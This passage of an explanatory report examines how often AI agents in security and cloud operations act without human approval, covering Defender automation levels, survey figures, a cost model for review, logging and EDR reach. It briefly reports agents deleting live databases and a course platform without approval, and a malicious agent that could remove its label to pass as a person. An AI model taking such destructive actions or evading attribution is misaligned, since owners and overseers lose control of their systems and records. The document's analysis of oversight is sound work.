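Many customers haven't decided which actions AI can take without review either. In a 2026 survey by the security company Cyware, only 32% of respondents had clear rules for using AI tools. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* asks whether blocking an IP address should count as a major decision, and what happens if the AI blocks the wrong one.

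### Defender's automation levels

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the company's EDR product, has offered five levels of permission for actions that follow an automated investigation. These actions include quarantining a file, stopping a service and disabling a driver, according to Microsoft. The intermediate levels depend on where a suspect file is stored. Suppose Defender finds copies of a malicious file in a temporary folder, in an employee's Documents folder and in the Windows system folder. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* implies the following results:

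| Level | Temporary folder | Documents | Windows folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Acts at once | Acts at once | Acts at once |
| Approval for core folders | Acts at once | Acts at once | Waits |
| Approval for non-temporary folders | Acts at once | Waits | Waits |
| Approval for all folders | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| No automated response | No automated investigation | No automated investigation | No automated investigation |

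A file's folder is a simple proxy for blast radius. Removing a temporary file seldom breaks anything, but removing a system file may stop the computer from starting. The method does not account for other differences, such as whether the computer belongs to a new employee or runs payroll.

Device groups can make up for some of this. Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups* explains that administrators can set a different automation level for each group, so a company could fully automate actions on laptops but require approval on payroll servers. If a computer matches several groups, Defender puts it only in the highest-ranked one. A payroll server that also matched a higher-ranked group for ordinary office computers would get full automation by mistake.

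Microsoft has gradually changed its defaults to allow more action without approval. Customers who joined before 16 August 2020 and had no device groups started with approval required for all folders, while later customers started with full automation. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that it would also move existing customers to full automation if they had opted into public previews (israelcohen, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, 2021).

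Microsoft calls full automation "reliable, efficient, and safe" and reports that customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels of automation. Microsoft's figure doesn't show how often the software removed a harmless file. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much malware they encountered.

Part of the 40% may come from actions that nobody approved in time. Defender treats a pending action as rejected when it expires after seven days. The IT company Everywan suggests in *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) that some older customers may have let proposals expire for years without realizing it. Such a customer would require approval for actions but have nobody reviewing them. Everywan sells a service that monitors such systems and doesn't say how many customers are affected, but the default makes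 such unnoticed expiry possible.

The levels also don't control everything Defender does. Microsoft says attack disruption can act without approval on devices set to one of the three Semi levels, which require some approvals. Defender could therefore contain a laptop on its own even if an administrator has selected "require approval for all folders." To exclude devices from automatic containment, an administrator must set their group to no automated response, which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices.

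In September 2026, Microsoft stopped running these investigations as a separate function of Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft (2026) says detection and response now happen automatically as part of its always-on antivirus protection. Microsoft doesn't say in the notice whether the approval levels still apply to what the antivirus removes, so customers who rely on those levels should test their settings. The change doesn't affect Defender for Office 365.

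### What security staff trust AI to decide

The 2026 SANS AI Survey collected 536 responses from security and IT professionals whose organizations used AI or planned to. One question asked in which areas they were confident in AI-generated security decisions "without human interaction". Respondents could select several answers, with the following results in Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*:

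| Area | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage and prioritization | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

These figures measure whether respondents trust AI, not what their organizations let it do. A respondent who trusts AI to classify threats may work at an organization that requires a person to approve every response, and one who distrusts it may work where Defender already contains laptops automatically. Bromiley nevertheless interprets the answers as showing where practitioners are willing to let AI act without review. He works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and another security company, Backslash, sponsored the survey.

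More respondents trusted AI with incident response than with confirming a real threat, which is odd because a sensible response depends on knowing the threat is real. Some may have been thinking of simpler response work, such as writing reports. The question was too broad to show whether they would let AI isolate a laptop or disable an account.

About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. The breakdown was 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten times, 13% eleven to twenty times and 9% more than twenty times, while 32% answered never. These counts don't give an error rate because they don't account for how much each team used the tool. A team that uses AI more will usually see more mistakes, even if its tool is better.

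The share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Robbins (2026), in *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, written for the automation vendor Swimlane, concludes that only 37% trust AI. That figure is simply 100% minus 63%, but someone can report a serious shortcoming in a tool and still trust it for certain decisions.

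Strike48, which sells security agents, surveyed 100 security leaders for its *Agentic Security Survey* (2026). Of these, 84% agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. The most common worry, shared by 71%, was that an agent might do something unintended or harmful.

### When acting at once is cheaper

A simple calculation can show which actions should wait for a person. Suppose software detects a possible attack and can either act immediately or ask for approval. Let:

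- p be the probability that the threat is real
- C be the cost of acting when it isn't
- D be the damage a real attack does while the action waits for review
- r be the cost of the review

If the software acts immediately, it makes a costly mistake only when the threat isn't real. The average cost is therefore (1 − p)C. If it waits, the company always pays for the review, and a real attack also does damage D before the reviewer approves the action. The average cost is pD + r. Acting at once is cheaper when:

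(1 − p)C < pD + r

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is 95% sure of an attack that would do $20,000 of damage during the wait, and that a review costs $50. Waiting then costs an average of:

0.95 × $20,000 + $50 = $19,050

Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work. If there is a 5% chance that isolating it is wrong, doing so immediately has an average cost of 0.05 × $500 = $25. This is less than the cost of waiting, so the software should act. Wrongly shutting down the company's main database costs $400,000, so at the same 5% chance the average cost is $20,000. This is slightly more than the cost of waiting, so the software should ask first.

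Rearranging the rule gives the probability above which acting at once is cheaper:

p > (C − r) ÷ (C + D)

The software would need to be more than about 95.2% sure before acting on the database, and its confidence is so close to that threshold that a tiny change would reverse the decision. For the laptop, the threshold is only 2.2%, because the damage from waiting far exceeds the cost of half a day's lost work. If waiting would allow only $200 of damage, the threshold for isolating the laptop would rise to 64%.

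The rule therefore helps more with clear cases than with close ones. Few companies can estimate p to within a percentage point. In the SANS survey, Bromiley found that 37% of respondents tracked precision, which is the average value of p for the threats a tool flags, and only 17% formally tracked the tool's false-positive rate, while 45% measured the time and money saved.

A company also has to apply the rule to all actions that could go wrong together, as a single decision. Suppose one faulty detection leads the software to isolate 1,000 laptops. Each isolation would easily pass on its own, but a mistake affecting all of them costs $500,000, so acting immediately costs an average of 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000. If the damage from waiting is still $20,000 in total, the software should ask for approval. Limits such as Microsoft's 10,000-message threshold for email serve this purpose. According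 to Everywan, Defender's former automated investigations similarly required approval before they spread to ten or more devices.

Closing an alert needs a different calculation, because here the mistake is to ignore a real attack. Let M be the total damage from an attack that nobody investigates. Closing the alert without review costs pM on average, while reviewing it still costs pD + r. Closing is cheaper when:

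p(M − D) < r

If a missed attack costs $200,000 and the other figures stay the same, closing alerts passes the test only if fewer than about one in 3,600 closed alerts is a real attack. The hypothetical triage agent described earlier was right about 99.95% of the alerts it closed, which means roughly one in 2,000 was a real attack, so it would fail. It would pass if a missed attack cost $100,000, which might be the case if later alerts usually reveal the attack before it does its full damage.

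Robbins recommends starting automation with clear false positives and keeping it away from chief executives' accounts. Closing false positives saves time, but by this calculation the AI has to be almost certain that an alert is harmless before closing it. Many teams don't collect the data they would need to judge this. Only 25% of respondents in the SANS survey tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught.

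### If the reviewer can be wrong

The rule assumes that a reviewer approves every correct action and rejects every wrong one. Without that assumption, waiting has two more costs. Let a be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer approves, m the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects, and L the damage from an attack after such a rejection. The average cost of waiting becomes:

r + p[(1 − m)D + mL] + (1 − p)aC

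In the database example, suppose the reviewer approves one wrong shutdown in five but never rejects a correct one. Waiting then costs $19,050 + 0.05 × 0.2 × $400,000 = $23,050. Shutting the database down at once costs $20,000, so a moderately unreliable reviewer is enough to make immediate shutdown cheaper than waiting. Rejecting correct actions also makes waiting more expensive if the attack does more damage when an action is rejected than when it is delayed.

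Removing the reviewer would save the company $3,050 per case, but a perfectly reliable reviewer would save $4,000. A less drastic action might save more. If the software could block outside connections to the database, and doing so by mistake cost $50,000, acting at once would cost an average of $2,500, assuming the block stopped the attack just as well.

The calculation also treats a certain loss of $20,000 as equal to a 5% chance of losing $400,000. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss might reasonably pay for review even when the rule favours acting at once.

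### The value and limits of human approval

Human approval is most useful when the reviewer has information the agent lacks. An approval request that named the production database would probably have prevented most of the accidental deletions described earlier. A reviewer may also know that a strange sign-in came from a colleague at a conference.

Requiring human approval delays the response, which can give an attack time to spread. Approval can also become routine. Reviewers may then accept an AI's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias.

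Bono's phishing trial, described earlier, provides some evidence that an agent's mistakes can mislead the people who review its work. Analysts who saw the agent's mistaken "harmless" verdicts missed more attacks than analysts who didn't. A person approving a containment action has to catch false alarms rather than missed attacks, so the effect may be larger or smaller there.

Evidence from daily work is weaker. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that analysts don't challenge confident, well-formatted answers. The percentages show that many SOCs lack agreed procedures, but they don't measure how often analysts accept wrong answers.

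Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when an agent is more accurate. If an agent sends 20 requests a day and is right 95% of the time, the reviewer sees about one mistake a day. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the reviewer sees about one every 50 days. If each review costs $50, the company then spends about $50,000 on reviews for every mistake it could catch, which may be worthwhile when the agent is acting on a database but not on a laptop.

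Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to disagree with an agent. One respondent to the SANS survey described a team that treats its AI as "a digital intern" and checks its work. The respondent warned that people who stop practising the AI's tasks won't be able to take over when it fails.

When an action is urgent and reversible, such as isolating a laptop, an organization can let the software act first and call an analyst immediately, rather than require advance approval or skip review altogether. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses little work if the analyst releases it within half an hour. This approach is less suitable for a production database, where even a few minutes offline could interrupt thousands of orders.

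When an action needs review, the form of the request can affect the decision. According to United Nations University, people using Perception can examine an agent's reasoning and suggest an alternative, as well as approve or reject its recommendation. An analyst who thinks disabling an account goes too far could propose ending its open sessions instead. Companies can also test their reviewers by occasionally adding a fake request that should be rejected. If reviewers approve one in five of these, the company can use that rate to estimate how often they approve real requests they should reject, and check whether the approval step is worth the delay.

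## What share of actions is taken without human approval

Most steps an AI agent takes in cloud or security work are lookups, such as log searches, and agents usually run these without asking anyone. The public data don't support a single figure for the share of changes to live systems that agents make without approval. Surveys ask security staff about their teams and don't count actions, while data on what agents do come mostly from programming.

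### One day, several answers

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 steps in a day, with these invented figures:

| | Steps | Unreviewed | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 9,700 | 9,700 | 100% |
| Minor changes, such as restarting a test server | 280 | 140 | 50% |
| Major changes, such as shutting down a live database | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All changes | 300 | 141 | 47% |
| All steps | 10,000 | 9,841 | 98% |

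The company's agents take 98% of their steps without approval, but people approve 95% of major changes. The 98% is high mostly because the agents make so many searches. If a better agent needed only a tenth as many, the share of steps taken without approval would fall to 87%, even though people approved exactly the same changes as before.

The share also changes if we count incidents instead of steps. Suppose the 10,000 steps came from 200 incidents. People approved 159 of the steps, so if each approval belonged to a different incident, a person approved something in about 80% of incidents. If the approvals were concentrated in fewer incidents, with about ten in each, the figure would be 8%.

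The company could also weight each change by the harm a mistake would do. At $100 for a minor change and $50,000 for a major one, the day's 300 changes put $1,028,000 at risk, of which $64,000, or 6%, came from unreviewed changes. The one unreviewed major change accounts for $50,000 of that, but it hardly affects any share in the table except the share for major changes.

It isn't always obvious whether a person approved an action. Claude Code deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform after he saw the agent announce its "destroy" command and didn't stop it. Failing to interrupt an agent isn't approval, so the deletion counts as unapproved. When an operator approves a plan with ten changes, all ten count as approved if the request listed them. A single command that isolates 1,000 laptops should probably count as 1,000 actions, because counting it as one would understate its effect.

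### Pre-approved actions and fixed rules

Pre-approved actions count as unreviewed, but they should have their own row. Suppose 120 of the 140 unreviewed minor changes were test server restarts allowed by a rule an administrator wrote specifically for them. The share of changes without individual approval would still be 47%, but only 7% (21 of 300) would also lack a specific rule allowing them.

Pre-approval can also be too broad to mean much. If an administrator who puts Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode has thereby authorized everything the agent's account can do, then the agent never does anything unauthorized. Under a stricter definition, a change would count as pre-approved only if someone had specified the operation, the kind of target and the conditions.

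Changes made by fixed rules need a separate total because no AI chose them. The Kubernetes autoscaler described earlier repeats its calculation every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day for each program it manages. With ten such programs, a company would have 57,600 unreviewed calculations a day, nearly six times as many as its agents' steps. Most of these calculations change nothing, but including them would make almost any company's share of unreviewed actions look close to 100%. Learned systems without a language model, such as Google's cooling control, also need a separate total. If an agent chooses a runbook and fixed code carries it out, the change belongs in the agents' total.

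Actions taken under AWS's new Greenlight service are harder to classify, because whether a human has approved them depends on how the rules are written. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, a company writes rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight translates them into mathematical form and checks an agent's actions against them. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that AWS enforces the rules outside the environment where the agent runs, so that the agent can't get around them. If a rule allows the agent to restart test servers at night, those restarts are pre-approved. But if a rule only forbids sharing customer data, nobody has approved the other actions the agent may still take.

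AWS chief executive Matt Garman presents Greenlight as an alternative to having people check every step. He told the re:Invent conference that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would get through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (the exact figure is nearer 37%). The share of unreviewed actions is a poor measure of safety on its own, because a company that replaced its human checks with Greenlight's rules would raise that share even if the rules stopped more mistakes than the people had.

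### What security staff report

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) comes closest to asking the right question. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, had security professionals choose the level of AI autonomy in their SOC:

| Answer | All | Chief information security officers | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
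| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The 14% is a share of respondents and can't be converted directly into a share of actions. "High" covers both a SOC where AI may take one kind of action without approval and one where it may disable any account. "Medium" means that AI can act with approval, but a SOC that chose it may also have software that acts without approval. For example, Microsoft's attack disruption contains devices automatically by default, and staff who have never seen it do so may not have considered it when answering. The 14% is twice the 7% of practitioners who called their deployment fully autonomous in the SANS AI Survey, but a SOC can let AI take some actions without approval and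 not be fully autonomous.

Organizations that have AI agents don't necessarily let them act without human approval. In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said their security tools included agentic AI, but 74% said they were limiting what AI could do in their SOC until it could explain its output better. Darktrace warns that some respondents may have confused different types of AI.

Security chiefs reported high autonomy twice as often as threat analysts. Darktrace thinks that leaders overestimate how advanced their organizations are and that practitioners are more realistic. That's plausible, but analysts may also be unaware of settings an administrator chose, and the two groups may work at different organizations. Darktrace doesn't give sample sizes alongside these results. The gap of nine percentage points could be chance if each group had 100 people, but almost certainly not if each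 had 400.

The 2026 SANS SOC Survey (Crowley) had 444 respondents who worked in monitoring or security operations. It asked, "Is AI/ML [machine learning] a defined part of your SOC operations?" In response, 36% said yes and another 43% said they used the tools outside a defined workflow, so 79% used AI in total. The rest either worked where the tools were prohibited or didn't know.

Neither figure measures how often AI acts without human approval. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot is using AI outside any defined workflow, but the AI doesn't change any systems. A SOC with AI in a defined workflow may require approval for every action or for none. The finding that 38% of respondents use vendors' AI products without customizing them is more useful here, because the vendor's default settings may largely determine which actions need approval in those SOCs.

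Other companies can also change the unit when they repeat a survey result. Elastic, which distributes the SANS report, restates 79% of respondents as 79% of SOCs. The actual share of SOCs could be higher or lower, because several respondents could work in the same SOC and a large SOC has more people who might answer.

### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. A tool call is a single request to run a program, such as a log search, so it's close to a "step" in the invented example. Anthropic's model Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, then estimated the call's risk, how independently the agent was working, and whether a person was involved.

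In Claude's analysis, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

Being "in the loop in some way" is a much weaker condition than approval, so the remaining 27% is not the share of unreviewed actions. If an engineer asks an agent why the checkout program keeps failing, the agent searches the logs twenty times, and the engineer reads its answer, Claude might well count a person as involved in all twenty searches, although the engineer approved none of them individually.

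Claude's estimates of human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic's researchers checked them by hand, Claude's judgments that nobody was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see inside its customers' software, where a person may review an action after the model requests it, so the true figure could be higher.

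The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls. If people supervise irreversible actions as often as others, 27% of these calls, or about 2,200, had no apparent human involvement. Without that assumption, the 0.8% and 27% figures allow any number from zero to 8,000. People may be more careful with irreversible actions, but human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%).

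Little of the study concerns cloud operations or security. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In one group of related calls, agents checked whether systems were healthy, and Claude rated these 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. In another, agents deployed fixes to live web applications, which Claude rated 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. This is consistent with agents having more freedom to inspect systems than to change them, but two groups are weak evidence, and the ratings don't measure whether a human approved the actions. The security groups with the highest ratings mostly involved attacks, such as stealing credentials, and Anthropic thinks many of those were tests.

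The sample also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a task with 500 calls was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as a task with one.

Anthropic has fuller records for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

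This may be a good way to supervise code edits, which are easy to test and reverse. It works less well if the agent can do serious damage before anyone reacts, as at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but these were also coding sessions with a person taking part. An operations agent, by contrast, may respond to a 3 a.m. alert with nobody watching.

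### A range for each class of action

These sources allow rough ranges for some classes of action, provided that one fills the gaps with assumptions.

**Lookups.** Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent both read data without approval by default. But according to Inside IT, AWS's Garman says many companies still approve agents' actions one by one, and ITWeb writes that most organizations have people check each step. Neither article gives a percentage, and AWS wants to sell Greenlight to these companies. Approving every lookup would also be tedious, since agents in the SREGym tests typically ran about 19 to 28 read commands before changing anything. If at most a fifth of all lookups take place in companies that check each one, which is a guess, 80% to 100% are unreviewed.

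**Security responses.** Darktrace's answers produce a very wide range because they don't show how many actions each SOC's AI takes. For a low estimate, take the threat analysts' answers and treat 100 respondents as 100 SOCs. AI can act alone in nine of them and needs approval in 58. Assume that AI takes equally many actions in each, and that in the nine SOCs it acts alone one time in ten:

(9 × 0.1) ÷ (9 + 58) ≈ 1%

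For a high estimate, take the security chiefs' answers, 18 and 75. Assume that AI takes ten times as many actions in SOCs where it can act alone, because nobody has to approve them, and that all of these are unreviewed:

(18 × 10) ÷ (18 × 10 + 75) ≈ 71%

Both estimates assume that AI never acts without human approval in the SOCs that answered "Medium". If automatic containment runs there without the respondents' knowledge, the true share could be higher than 71%.

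AWS DevOps Agent makes no changes to cloud resources without human approval, while the share of unapproved changes for Azure SRE Agent depends on its run mode. Calculating an average share would require knowing how many changes each product makes in each mode.

Claude Code offers a rough substitute, if engineers treat cloud changes as they treat code. With automatic approval in 20% of sessions, and equally many changes in every session, 20% of changes would be unreviewed. If automatic approval covered 40% of sessions and those sessions had three times as many changes as the rest, the share would be:

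(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6) ≈ 67%

Engineers are probably more careful with live systems than with code on a laptop, so the low end could be close to zero.

| Class of action | Range for the unreviewed share | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 80% to 100% | At most a fifth take place where people check each one |
| Closing alerts | All of the alerts that Microsoft's phishing agent judges harmless; no range for other products | That agent's default says little about its competitors |
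| Security responses, such as isolating a laptop | 1% to 71% | How many more actions AI takes where it can act alone |
| Changes to cloud resources | 0% to 67% | Engineers' habits with code carry over to cloud systems |
| Deleting cloud resources | No range; Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent refuse to delete | Four accidents show that other agents can delete without approval, but not how often |

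The true shares could lie outside these ranges, which are not confidence intervals. The ranges for security responses and cloud changes are so wide that they are consistent both with people still controlling most changes and with people having largely given up control.

The share of all steps taken without approval is easier to estimate because most steps are lookups. If an agent makes 19 lookups and two changes in a typical incident, 72% of its steps are taken without approval even when people approve both changes and a fifth of the lookups. The true share is therefore probably between 70% and 100%, but we can infer almost nothing from it about who controls the changes. Anthropic found a human in the loop for 73% of calls, which doesn't contradict this estimate because someone can be in the loop without approving a step.

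Vendors' totals could narrow the ranges only if they also counted actions that people approved. Suppose a vendor reported that its software had automatically disabled 50,000 accounts in a month. The share disabled without approval would be 50% if analysts had approved another 50,000, and 5% if they had approved another 950,000. The share can't be calculated from claims about speed either. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that the company uses AI to detect and respond to threats far faster than people could, which could be true whether people approve most of the responses or none.

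### What logs would need to record

A company could measure the share of agent actions taken without human approval if its control-plane logs recorded which agent took each action, who (if anyone) approved it, and how serious the consequences could be.

The identity of the agent is becoming easier to record. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a method for agents that run on engineers' laptops and use their accounts:

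1. When a coding agent starts another program, it leaves a label in that program's settings. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this.
2. Steele's software looks for such a label before it hands out temporary AWS credentials.
3. It then sends the agent's name and session number to a login service, which puts them in a signed token.
4. AWS copies them from the token into its CloudTrail log.

The example log entry includes the person the agent was working for, the agent (a coding tool called Amp), its session and the laptop. An investigator could use the session number to find the conversation that led to a deleted resource. Steele describes the detection as "best-effort" because a malicious agent could remove its label and appear to be a person. Steele had AI write the demonstration code and hasn't reviewed it closely.

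The example entry has no field for approval. People often approve actions in another program, such as a chat channel or the coding tool itself, so a missing approval could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. AWS DevOps Agent avoids this ambiguity by recording approvals in CloudTrail too. A thorough log would also include what the approver saw and for how long, because someone who approves twenty requests in a minute has little time to review them.

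The entry also doesn't record the possible consequences. It gives the name of the operation, which in Steele's example is a harmless request to confirm an account's identity. The name alone is often not enough to judge the consequences, because deleting a storage volume may be routine on a test system and disastrous on a live one. A company could label its resources as "test" or "live" in advance and have software sort the log entries automatically, but someone has to keep the labels up to date.

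Control-plane logs also omit many of these actions. Database queries go through the data plane, agents close alerts in the security team's own software, and EDR software isolates laptops. A complete count would have to combine records from all these systems, which is even harder for companies that use several clouds. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern such agents as one environment, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem.

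With good records, counting the unreviewed changes would be quick. A random sample of 400 changes would usually give their share to within about five percentage points. The company in the invented example makes 300 changes a day, so two days would provide enough to sample. Its 20 major changes a day are few enough to check individually.

Another option is to inspect the code that runs an agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring this code for autonomy without running the agent. The score would show what the agent can do alone, not how often it does so, but it could still set a useful upper limit on the share of actions taken without approval. For example, if the code always waits for approval before a change and works as intended, the share of changes made without approval is zero.

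### IAM for Agents

AWS's access system, IAM, works largely through roles, sets of permissions that people and programs can use. IAM for Agents, which AWS announced in December 2026, gives every agent its own identity, which should make agents easier to tell apart in logs. According to Inside IT, other software can verify these identities cryptographically, and an agent that has one doesn't need to use an employee's permissions.

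Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes what may be the same service or a closely related one, without using the name. AWS gives each agent an identity based on information from the service that runs it, and customers can trace its actions in CloudTrail even if other agents share its role. The feature is in preview and works only for agents on two AWS services, one for Kubernetes and one built for agents. It would not cover an agent on an engineer's laptop, like the one that deleted Grigorev's course platform.

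AWS had announced few details by early December. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) found no price or date for general release, and couldn't establish how the new identities would work with a customer's existing roles. It also notes that a company can't give an identity to an agent it doesn't know about. Continuum's new list of unregistered agents could help companies find such agents, and according to Inside IT, the list will also cover Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

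AWS's *Document history for IAM* shows that since April 2021, administrators have been able to attribute actions by requiring anyone using a role to supply an identity, which then appears in CloudTrail. But they had to set this up themselves. If IAM for Agents gives every agent an identity automatically, many more companies will have usable records.

With those records, a company could count how many changes each of its agents made in AWS. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the service records approvals or consequences, so the company would have to add both from other sources to work out the unreviewed share. An industry-wide figure would require many companies to publish such counts using the same definitions, especially of pre-approved actions. In the invented example, counting pre-approved actions differently changes the share from 47% to 7%.

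## How far endpoint security software reaches and what it may do

When an AI agent isolates a laptop, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor on the laptop carries out the order. These sensors have some of the widest privileges of any program on a company's computers, and one vendor update can change how millions of them behave. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. An AI agent's mistake could spread through similar channels, although AI didn't cause that outage.

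### Why sensors run in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It starts programs, allocates memory and controls access to files and hardware. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can do these things only through the kernel. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, the kernel closes it and the rest of the computer keeps running. The same error in kernel code usually forces Windows to stop the whole machine.

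Security vendors add their own code to the kernel as drivers. Most drivers operate hardware such as a graphics card, but a security driver monitors what other programs do. Suppose an employee opens an attachment that contains ransomware:

1. The attachment asks Windows to start a program.
2. Windows notifies the sensor's driver before the program runs.
3. The sensor checks the program against its rules and models.
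4. The driver blocks the program, or lets it run and keeps watching.
5. If the program starts overwriting files, Windows notifies the driver again, and the sensor can stop it.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons for running security software as a kernel driver. A kernel driver can monitor the whole system and load early in startup, before malicious software that also tries to load early. It may process heavy network traffic faster than a user-mode program. It also resists removal, even by an attacker with administrator rights, who could close most other programs.

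Drivers also help a sensor reverse malicious changes and keep working while a computer is in a low-power mode, according to *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024) by the security vendor Sophos. Sophos had five kernel drivers on Windows at the time. Microsoft found four CrowdStrike driver modules on a machine that had crashed.

Microsoft recommends keeping the kernel part of endpoint security software small. A minimal driver can collect data and block programs, while more complicated work, such as reading updates, runs in user mode. A fault there is then less likely to crash the computer.

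### Commands from the console

Kernel access determines what a sensor can see and block on its own machine. Vendors also give customers a console, usually a website, from which staff can send commands to any computer with a sensor. An analyst can use it to isolate a laptop. This blocks most of the laptop's network connections but normally keeps it connected to the console, so the analyst can keep investigating and release it later. Many consoles can also run a script on a chosen machine, which is a much broader power than isolation because a script can copy files, change settings or delete data.

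The vendor has a third way to reach the same machines, through updates that change what the sensors look for and how they respond.

| Route | Who normally controls it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | The sensor, following its rules | Monitor and block activity on one machine |
| Console | The customer's staff, AI agents with access, and sometimes the vendor's staff | Isolate machines, run scripts or change policies, on one machine or thousands |
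| Update channel | The vendor | Change the rules or the software on every customer's machines |

An AI agent can use a sensor's privileges without running in the kernel, but it needs an account that can send commands through the console or the programming interface behind it. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described a workspace in which customers set the autonomy of each agent and workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution". If an agent calls a tool that counts as sensitive, it pauses and asks an analyst, who can approve the request, reject it with a reason, or inspect the agent's earlier steps. Analysts can also stop an agent mid-task.

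Such controls work only if customers set them carefully. If a customer classifies "run a script" as sensitive but "isolate a machine" as routine, for example, an agent could cut off the payroll server without approval. CrowdStrike's approval requests originally applied to single tool calls, and the company planned to extend them to whole agents and workflows by the end of 2026.

According to Business Standard, Microsoft's Perception agents work with Defender and Microsoft's identity and device-management products, and with other companies' products through more than 500 connectors. An agent with write access to all of these could isolate an employee's laptop and also disable the employee's account.

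### How many machines have these sensors

Public figures on the reach of endpoint security software count different things. CrowdStrike (2026) says that its software runs on "hundreds of millions of devices" and that it has "more endpoint real estate than anyone". Both claims come from a press release for a new product. The release doesn't define "device", so the count might include phones and virtual machines as well as laptops.

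Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon Update Makes the Endpoint the Hub for AI Security* reports that CrowdStrike's sensors had detected nearly 160 million installations of AI applications. A laptop with four such applications would count four times, so the figure doesn't show how many devices have them. If every device had four, 160 million installations would mean 40 million devices.

The 2024 outage gives a minimum for the number of devices with CrowdStrike's sensor. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. The sensor was also installed on Macs, Linux machines, and Windows computers that were switched off or had an older version of it. If the update affected between 20% and 85% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the company had between 10 million and about 43 million of them in July 2024.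 Those percentages are guesses, but "hundreds of millions" would be a large increase in two years unless CrowdStrike now counts more kinds of device.

Microsoft can potentially reach more devices than CrowdStrike. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* cites Microsoft's figure of more than a billion Windows devices, and Defender Antivirus is on by default. But many customers replace it with another product, and it is not the same as Defender for Endpoint, which security teams control through a console. So CrowdStrike's claim to have more endpoints than anyone could be true only under a narrower definition, such as endpoints with paid EDR.

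In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported more than 1.5 million customers across Defender and four other product families. This count doesn't show how many computers run Defender for Endpoint, because customers can range from a dental practice with six computers to a bank with 200,000, and some may use only Microsoft's sign-in service. An average of 100 computers per customer would give a total of 150 million, and an average of 500 would give 750 million, but either total could include computers that don't run Defender for Endpoint.

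Revenue is no easier to convert:

devices = revenue from sensors ÷ average price per device

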